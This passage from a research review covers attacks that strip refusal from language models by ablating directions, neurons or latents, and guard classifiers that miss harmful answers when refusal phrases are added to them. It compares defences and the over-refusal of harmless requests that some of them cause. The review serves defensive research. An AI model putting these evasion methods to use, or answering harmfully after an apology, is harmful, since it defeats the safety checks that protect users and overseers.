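Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families. In the most vulnerable guard, at least one of three refusal phrases changed the verdict on 37.7% of harmful responses, while unrelated sentences did so on only 0.7%. In two guards whose training data included more varied safe responses, the refusal phrases changed around 5% of verdicts, close to the rates for unrelated sentences. This comparison supports the explanation, although the guards also differed in other ways.

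The researchers partly corrected the problem without retraining by ablating a small set of attention heads and neurons that contributed to the shortcut in each of seven guards. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before.

Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases themselves and did not test responses from ablated models. But models sometimes combine refusal wording with an answer, as Kazei's steered model and Claude Fable 5.1 did. If, after a partial ablation, the model still apologizes but gives the harmful content, a guard with this weakness would miss more responses than its score on ordinary test data suggests.

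The same weakness could distort experiments, since researchers often use guard models to measure harmful compliance. Llama Guard 3 was among the affected guards. If a guard labels some harmful answers as safe, an ablation might appear less effective than it is.

It is also hard to measure how many harmful responses a filter misses, because classifiers disagree about which responses are harmful. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), one classifier labelled 75.1% of the ablated models' non-refusing responses harmful, and another labelled 55.8%.

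### Hosted and downloaded models

A filter protects people only if whoever runs the model also runs the filter. When a company hosts a model, users can only send and receive text, so they cannot ablate the model's activations or switch off a classifier. Refusal is therefore more likely to fail through a jailbreak or as a side effect of fine-tuning. The company can screen every exchange, and can keep a separate classifier unchanged when it updates the model.

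*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) points out that users of open weights can run their own code when the model generates text. They can therefore leave out the developer's filters, however good those are. A developer can publish a guard model alongside the weights but cannot make anyone use it.

Large models have this problem too. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that removing one direction from a model with about 320 billion parameters reduced its refusal rates on seven sets of harmful prompts from 51–100% to 8–48%. A third party that hosts such a model can choose to add its own filter, but the filter is not part of the weights.

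Hosting does not guarantee protection either. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had not been running on exchanges with contractors for about 11 months.

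## Can models be trained to keep refusing after an ablation?

A filter works only while someone runs it, so the developer of a downloadable model has a reason to look for protection inside the weights. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that refusal in current chat models is fail-open, like an electronic lock that opens when the power fails. Many directions may be related to refusal, but removing one is often enough to make the model comply. Their goal is to make refusal fail-closed, like a lock that stays locked when the power fails.

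Their ablations of four chat models agree with Arditi and colleagues' results, and reasoning models behave much the same way. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed one direction from GPT-OSS-20B, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 93.4% to 3.5%.

Jailbreaks can exploit the same weakness. After Coalson and Hong gave Gemma 2 9B extra refusal training, one jailbreak still succeeded on 82% of harmful requests. It reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity lowered the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Any other refusal-related directions in the model did not make up for the loss of this one.

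### Training without the directions found so far

Coalson and Hong's remedy is to take away the directions a model uses for refusal and train it to refuse without them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Search the current model for a refusal direction with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient-based method.
2. Add this direction to the ones from earlier rounds, and project the whole set out at every layer and token position while the model processes harmful requests.
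3. Train the model to refuse those requests in this state.
4. On harmless requests, leave the activations alone and train the model to keep its next-token probabilities close to those of the original model.

The next round starts from the updated model, and there are ten rounds in all. Because the directions may overlap, projecting them out one after another could put back part of an earlier one. Coalson and Hong therefore first compute perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k that span the same space, and then remove everything in that space:

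h′ = h − (h·q₁)q₁ − … − (h·q_k)q_k

The quantity that training minimises is

(loss on refusals, with directions removed) + λ × (divergence from the original model on harmless requests)

with λ set to 1. The second term matters a great deal. With λ at zero, Gemma 2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests.

Removing all the earlier directions, not just the latest, is meant to stop the model from falling back on an old one. Suppose the first round removes r₁ and the model learns to refuse through r₂. If the second round removed only r₂, the model could go back to using r₁ without learning a new way to refuse. It would then still refuse if either direction were removed, but not if both were.

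### ReFAT and DeepRefusal

Two earlier methods train models to keep refusing when a single direction is ablated. One is ReFAT, which Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues introduced in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). During training, they ablate the refusal direction on a random share of harmful requests and teach the model to refuse anyway. They recompute the direction every few steps because it changes with the weights. When they ablated the direction after training, Llama 3 8B sometimes began in a friendly tone, as the undefended model did, but went on to refuse.

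*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, the method removes that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and also trains the model to refuse after the first words of a harmful answer. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after each method's own researchers ablated a refusal direction.

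| Method | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 36.9% |
| | Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 0.0% |

The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable because the studies used different forms of ablation and different judges. Even the undefended Llama 3 8B scored 53.3% in one study and 92.5% in the other.

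In Llama 2, the defence worked against the old refusal direction but often failed against a new one. When Xie and colleagues ablated the original model's refusal direction in the trained model, harmful compliance was zero. The 36.9% came from ablating a direction they computed for the trained model itself. Training had apparently moved part of refusal to another direction.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Harmful compliance in Llama 3 8B after ablation was then 75.8%, compared with 0.2% when they kept the direction fixed. They found the recomputed directions unstable, which is hard to reconcile with ReFAT's results.

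Later tests were less favourable to both methods. On Llama 3 8B, Coalson and Hong measured harmful compliance of 16.0% to 37.5% for DeepRefusal, depending on how they computed the direction. They left ReFAT out because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT on eight models and gave each a combined score for safety, response quality and retained knowledge. On five models, ReFAT scored lower than the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival defence. They also used default settings, so better tuning might have helped ReFAT.

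### Ten directions removed together

Coalson and Hong tested fail-closed training on Llama 3 8B by removing the ten directions used in training cumulatively, first one, then two, and so on. With all ten removed, harmful compliance rose from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a variant in which each round removed only the newest direction, and its harmful compliance climbed steadily to 97%.

This is good evidence that removing the directions together during training makes a difference. But the last round of training removes these same ten directions, while the variant never had to refuse with all ten removed at once. The test therefore mostly shows that the model learned its training task and can apply it to new requests. It provides little evidence about directions that training did not cover.

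The result also doesn't establish that the model has ten backups. If the model still refuses with all ten directions ablated, something outside those ten must be producing the refusals. A single mechanism could explain the result, even if the ten directions no longer mattered.

Adding the directions one at a time gives some evidence that they matter. Three of them reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 10%, and two more reduced it to below 80%. In the variant, five directions also reduced compliance to below 80%, but only one of them reduced it to below 10%.

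The later directions seem to contribute little in normal use. On harmful requests, the model's activations averaged a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five directions and close to zero with directions six to ten. In a separate analysis, eight of the ten were reliably more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, so some of the later directions must respond slightly. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may teach the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss.

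The first five directions do not respond to jailbreaks fully independently. Two automated attacks weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%. A third attack weakened all five by 10% to 15%. Coalson and Hong call this fail-closed because some activity always remained.

### Searching the trained model again

Someone who wants to ablate a trained model can search it for a new refusal direction, so a fairer test is to repeat the search after training. Coalson and Hong did this for four models, once with averages and once with the gradient-based method, and ablated each direction separately. Each table cell gives harmful compliance after ablating the averaged direction, then after ablating the gradient-based one. "Refusal training" means further training, without ablation, on refusals that follow a harmful opening.

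| Model | Undefended | Refusal training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5%, 63.5% | 1.0%, 6.5% | 1.0%, 2.5% | 1.5%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0%, 93.0% | 2.0%, 16.0% | 16.0%, 37.5% | 0.0%, 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0%, 93.0% | 1.5%, 4.5% | 0.0%, 22.0% | 0.0%, 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0%, 44.0% | 42.5%, 22.5% | 9.0%, 6.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest average, at 2.5%, and in three of the models ablating a new direction produced almost no harmful compliance. But in Llama 3 8B, ablating one new direction produced 17.0% harmful compliance, far more than ablating the ten old directions together. That model still had a partial point of failure that the ten-direction test did not detect.

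Simple refusal training did about as well on Llama 3 8B, although it never exposed the model to an ablation. But that model complied with only 26% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 92% after fail-closed training. A model that refuses too readily may still refuse often after someone removes a direction. The advantage of fail-closed training here is that the model kept refusing after an ablation without refusing as many harmless requests beforehand.

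Coalson and Hong didn't remove several new directions at once, although removing several worked better than removing one in Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments. The figures in the table may therefore understate what a more persistent search would achieve.

Coalson and Hong also tested what happens when someone supplies the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Across five models, fail-closed training reduced average harmful compliance from 49.6% to 21.7%. But Llama 3 8B still complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of harmful requests, even though it had refused nearly all of them with ten directions removed. A backup for one part of the refusal process evidently doesn't protect the others. DeepRefusal trains models directly on compliant openings, and Xie and colleagues measured 0.4% compliance for their version of Llama 3 8B.

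The models' refusals did become harder to break by switching off neurons. In three of four undefended models, switching off neurons associated with safety raised harmful compliance to at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, no model reached that level of compliance until its accuracy had fallen by about 19%. The training had not targeted neurons, so this is some evidence that it makes refusal more redundant in general.

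### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

Coalson and Hong made the widest comparison, which tested six jailbreak attacks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, with no ablation at test time. Latent adversarial training, one of the alternatives, changes a model's internal activations in whatever way most encourages harmful answers, and trains the model to resist. Continuous adversarial training does the same with the vectors that represent the input tokens. The table gives averages over the five models. "Borderline" requests are harmless ones that sound harmful.

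| Training | Harmful compliance | Compliance with all harmless requests | Compliance with borderline requests | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 95.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 88.5% | 79.6% | 62.9% |
| Latent adversarial | 2.1% | 77.6% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% | 59.6% | 62.8% |
| Continuous adversarial | 4.5% | 70.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
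| Refusal training | 11.1% | 77.8% | 58.8% | 55.4% |

The lead over latent adversarial training was only 0.44 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B. One attack succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the fail-closed Gemma 2 9B, down from 82% for the undefended model. The same attack never succeeded against the versions trained with DeepRefusal or latent adversarial training.

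The stronger argument for fail-closed training is that it does less harm to ordinary use. It still reduced compliance with borderline requests by almost 13 points on average, and from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B. These figures come from only 50 prompts per model. In an additional test on IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the DeepRefusal model complied with fewer harmful requests under jailbreaks than the fail-closed model (0.7% against 1.9%), but it also complied with only 38% of borderline requests, compared with 100% for the fail-closed model.

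More ablation during training can cause over-refusal. When Xie and colleagues raised DeepRefusal's probability of ablation from zero to one, refusals of harmless requests in Llama 3 8B rose from 20% to 49.5%. They chose a probability of one half, which gave 28.5%. Coalson and Hong also remove directions throughout training, but their penalty for departing from the original model on harmless requests may keep over-refusal down.

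### Making the direction harder to find

A different approach is to leave refusal as it is and spoil the estimate of its direction. The INSEP method from Brugere and colleagues trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction computed from averages. It reduces the quantity

d = (difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the means along the direction are 5 and −5 and both variances are 4, then d = 100/8 = 12.5. Moving the means to 1 and −1 reduces d to 0.5. The direction then carries little information about harm, so removing it should have little effect on refusal. Other terms in the training loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

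After a standard ablation, Qwen 2.5 7B trained with INSEP had an average harm score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. But the prompts used to compute the attack directions largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues also did not test directions optimised on the trained model, the kind that exposed the weakness in Coalson and Hong's Llama 3.

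Hiding a direction offers little protection if a new search can find it again. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) reports that three simpler defences of Llama 3 8B failed once the experimenters recomputed the direction on the defended model. Harmful compliance was then 68% to 92%, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. The paper's own method adds misleading signals designed to survive such a search. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the network to read them. This raised refusal after ablation by only 2.16 points in Llama 3 8B and by 14.70 points in Gemma 2 9B, where general ability fell more.

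### Recovery after a harmful answer

Coalson and Hong found that in some of the jailbreaks that succeeded against Gemma 2 9B after fail-closed training, the model began with an affirmative answer but often refused later in the same response. This suggests that it still represented the request as harmful.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, studied recovery in conversations where 48 students tried to jailbreak the chat model Minerva 7B. A safety classifier found an unsafe response in 202 of 597 conversations, and in 87 of those the model later gave a safe one. This is weak evidence about a backup mechanism because the students changed only the prompts, which left the model's refusal mechanism intact. A safe answer to a harmless follow-up question also counted as recovery, and the classifier agreed with human labels in only 77% of conversations.

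### Further fine-tuning

Anyone who can ablate a downloaded model can also retrain it. Coalson and Hong report no tests of retraining, and Xie and colleagues place it outside the scope of their work. Brugere and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 1B with seven defences, including ReFAT, latent adversarial training and INSEP. After brief fine-tuning on harmful examples, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.73, and the defended models scored between 0.71 and 0.79. Under the most effective ablation, by contrast, the defended models scored between almost zero and 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the undefended model.

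Neither DeepRefusal nor fail-closed training was among the seven, and the model was very small. Fail-closed training might hold up better, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to. It prepares a model to lose a limited set of directions, whereas fine-tuning can weaken all of the model's routes to refusal at once.

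## How can researchers tell why an ablation failed?

Suppose a researcher zeroes an SAE latent that is strongly active on harmful requests, and the model still refuses them. The latent may only correlate with refusal. It may contribute to refusal, but other features may be enough to produce it on their own. A backup mechanism may have taken over after the ablation. Or the ablation may have missed layers or positions where the same information remains.

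Three further experiments can separate these explanations in simple cases.

| Explanation | Does removing the latent's direction at every layer and position stop refusal? | Does the original ablation stop refusal if later components are held at their normal outputs? | Does the latent matter once the other candidates are gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent only correlates with refusal | No | No | No |
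| Other features also carry refusal | No | No | Yes |
| A backup takes over | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ablation missed layers or positions | Yes | No | No |

Researchers can extend the ablation to distinguish an incomplete ablation from the other three explanations. They can also hold later components at their normal outputs, which stops a backup from responding but doesn't affect features that were supporting refusal all along. To tell whether a latent contributes to refusal or only correlates with it, they can remove the other candidates.

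In real cases, several explanations may be true at once, and the wider ablation would also remove a backup that writes along the latent's direction.

### Latents that predict a behaviour without causing it

Researchers usually look for latents whose activity tracks the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether such latents also have the largest effects when ablated. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked 39 latents by how well they predicted the answer. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though doing so changed the activation only a quarter as much.

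A latent can predict refusal without causing it, because features can occur together. Suppose one latent responds to violent words and another to danger, both are active on exactly the same prompts, and refusal depends only on the danger latent. Both latents predict refusal perfectly, but zeroing the one for violent words has no effect on refusal.

Guo and colleagues picked the Turkish example after seeing their results, but their wider tests on four models agree with it. They estimated the effect of each ablation from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation:

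predicted change in output ≈ (change in activation) · (gradient of output)

When an ablation had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap when Gemma 2 9B was told to answer factual questions incorrectly. They ranked latents by their alignment with a probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 latents appeared in the top 200 of both lists. Ablating latents from both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random latents changed 1%.

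Neither study examined refusal, but if the same holds there, a latent that is active on every harmful request could still be a poor target for ablation.

### When either of two components is enough

A latent can also have no measurable effect because something else does the same job. Suppose components A and B can each trigger refusal alone. Let a and b equal 1 when the component is present and 0 when it is ablated, and let the refusal signal be

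R = a + b − ab

| Components removed | Refusal signal |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Ablating either A or B alone doesn't change the signal R, so both appear unimportant in single ablations. The gradient doesn't reveal A's effect either, because the sensitivity of R to a is 1 − b, which is zero while B is present. An irrelevant component C would get the same scores. But once A is ablated, also ablating B lowers R from 1 to 0, while ablating C still has no effect.

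The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this difference. The researcher starts with a primary set of components already known to matter, then calculates for every other component

growth = (size of its effect with the primary set removed) − (size of its effect with the primary set present)

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the next-token logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as zero effect, which is appropriate because it doesn't change the probabilities. The components whose effects grow most after the ablation are the most likely backups.

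The main test used GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, with the three name mover heads as the primary set. The aim was to find the eight known backup heads among the other 141 heads. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| How the heads were ranked | Score (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
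| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

The ranking placed four of the eight known backups in the top eight and six in the top 20. When the researchers started from other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did about as much damage as removing the name movers, the score fell to 0.40. The method's results therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much damage their removal did.

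A further test held the top eight heads at their normal outputs after the name movers were ablated. This lowered the model's preference for the right name by a further 0.90 logits, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. The intact model's preference is 2.57 logits. The known backups also roughly tripled their direct support for the right name, from 0.57 to 1.68, so they did more than stop opposing it. The drop alone couldn't show this, because holding an opposing component at its normal output would also lower the preference.

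A component's effect can grow without the component switching on. In the example, B is equally active throughout, and its effect grows only because A no longer makes it redundant. The effect can also appear to grow because researchers count refusals instead of measuring the signal behind them. Suppose A and B each add 3 to a signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 2. Removing B prevents no refusals while A is present and all of them once A is gone, even though it lowers the signal by 3 both times. Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring the logits of refusal words as well as the refusal rate.

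The method has so far been tried on attention heads, not on SAE latents or refusal. Prakash and colleagues' silent latents would be natural candidates for testing it. The evidence is also weaker outside the name-copying task. In 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, growth agreed with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Layers and positions that the ablation missed

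Researchers can check for an incomplete ablation by training a probe on later layers to see whether the information has come back. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes erasing the direction that encoded an object's spatial extent. After one more attention step, a linear probe could explain 90.9% of the variation in spatial extent, compared with 91.2% when nothing had been erased. This does not establish whether the model rebuilt the old representation or formed a new one, or whether it used either.

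Ablating at more layers may not fix a failed ablation, and can make it less effective. In 26 comparisons on two of the models in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept at several layers never suppressed it more than removing it at the best single layer. This may be because the first ablation changes the activations that later layers receive, so directions computed from the intact model no longer match them. Researchers could test this by recomputing each direction after applying the earlier ablations.

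An ablation can also fail because it misses the token positions where a feature is active. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models that Guo and colleagues tested, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents, although the gradient predicted one. Nearly all of these latents were inactive at the last token of the prompt, the only position the probe read, so an ablation confined to that token would have missed them too.

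### One latent with many effects

Even a complete ablation may work on some prompts and fail on others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the logits changed each time, and checked whether the changes all pointed in roughly the same direction.

Only 25 of the 10,632 latents associated with facts about cities and countries had a consistent direction of effect, as did 3 of the 239 associated with tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The low number makes sense for copying, because removing the latent should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Many of the other latents fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues looked for, but this does not show that their effects were random.

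An average can hide a real effect on refusal. If zeroing a latent raises the logit of a refusal word by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is zero. Reporting results separately for different kinds of request would reveal the effect.

### Comparisons with other ablations

Removing almost anything from a model can change its output, so researchers need to compare the ablation with an unrelated one of similar strength. A common control, used in *REINS* (2026), is to zero the same number of randomly chosen latents. But most latents are inactive at any given token, so zeroing a random set may remove almost nothing.

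Hoang and colleagues used a stricter control: 20 random sets of latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones they were testing. In one task, zeroing nine selected latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. In another, zeroing the selected latents cut accuracy to 95.7% and zeroing the random ones cut it to 98.3%, so zeroing any similarly active latents would probably have caused about 40% of that small drop.

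Comparing an ablation with that of a random set, even a well-matched one, cannot show that its effect is specific to one behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks. Ablating a task's own set usually did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. But ablating the set for a different task did nearly as much damage; the difference averaged 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the components. Sets of individual neurons were much more task-specific. A comparable control for refusal would ablate latents that matter for some other behaviour and check whether refusals fall just as much.

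### What to put in place of the latent

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for an ablated component, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it can take a model far from its usual activations. Researchers can instead use the component's mean over a set of prompts, or its value on another prompt. Both methods remove only the information that varies across those prompts.

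The choice of prompts used to compute the mean therefore matters. Suppose a latent has an average strength of 4 on harmless requests and 6 on harmful ones. On a harmful request, zeroing it removes all 6, though only 2 of that is related to harm. Replacing it with the harmless mean removes only those 2. If zeroing stops refusal but the harmless mean doesn't, zeroing may have disrupted the model more generally. Replacing the latent with its mean over harmful requests leaves it at 6, so the model keeps refusing because the ablation changed nothing.

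The type of replacement had little effect on conditional co-ablation, which scored between 0.941 and 0.974 on the name-copying task with zero, mean, resampled and random replacements. Single ablations scored between 0.603 and 0.753.

An experiment with an SAE also needs a run in which the SAE rebuilds the activation with nothing removed. Suppose this alone stops 15% of refusals, and rebuilding without the latent stops 20%. Removing the latent then accounts for only 5 percentage points. Hoang and colleagues used this baseline when they measured changes in logits. Researchers can instead add the reconstruction error back, as Hoang and colleagues did when they measured accuracy.

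Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back avoids damage, but that error may contain part of the refusal signal. Yeo and colleagues passed Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction through SAEs trained on the base model, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, so about 26% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.86²) was missing. With SAEs trained further on chat data, the similarity was 0.98 and the missing share about 4%. Ablating latents cannot remove what the SAE leaves in the error, so an ablation may fail only because the SAE is poor.

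### Did the model really refuse?

All of these tests depend on classifying the responses correctly. Searching for refusal phrases is still a common way to do this, for example in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). When Wang and colleagues checked some of their results on needless refusals by hand, the phrase search had caught most refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, and its results on harmful requests differed only slightly from human judgement. But the absence of a refusal phrase can mean several things.

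| Response to a harmful request | Refusal phrase? | Harmful content? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compliance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deflection or irrelevant answer | No | No | Yes |
| Gibberish | No | No | No |
| Apology followed by help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yeo and colleagues suppressed latents in Llama 3.1 8B so strongly that the model became unstable. It repeated "the" over and over when asked how to make a toxic pesticide, and gave ordinary advice on starting a small business when asked how to start an illegal brothel. Phrase matching and Llama Guard counted these responses as successful jailbreaks, but a classifier that checks whether the response carries out the request did not.

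Researchers need both a harmfulness judge and a coherence check, but even together these can't distinguish a refusal from a deflection. Khindkar and Povarova's ablated Gemma often deflected, and Qwen gave non-committal replies when Huang and colleagues masked many of its attention heads. Brugere and colleagues address this by using a judge model to assess separately whether the response refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. They use a different model to score harm, so a single judge's mistakes can't distort every measure.

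A coherence check can also be too easy to pass. Tiwari and colleagues counted an answer as coherent if it was "True" or "False", and every answer after the ablation passed. But in one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False". The model had been told to answer incorrectly, and its accuracy did not rise above the original 40%. The ablation had mostly made the model more likely to say "False", but someone who counted only changed answers might have concluded that it had disabled deception.
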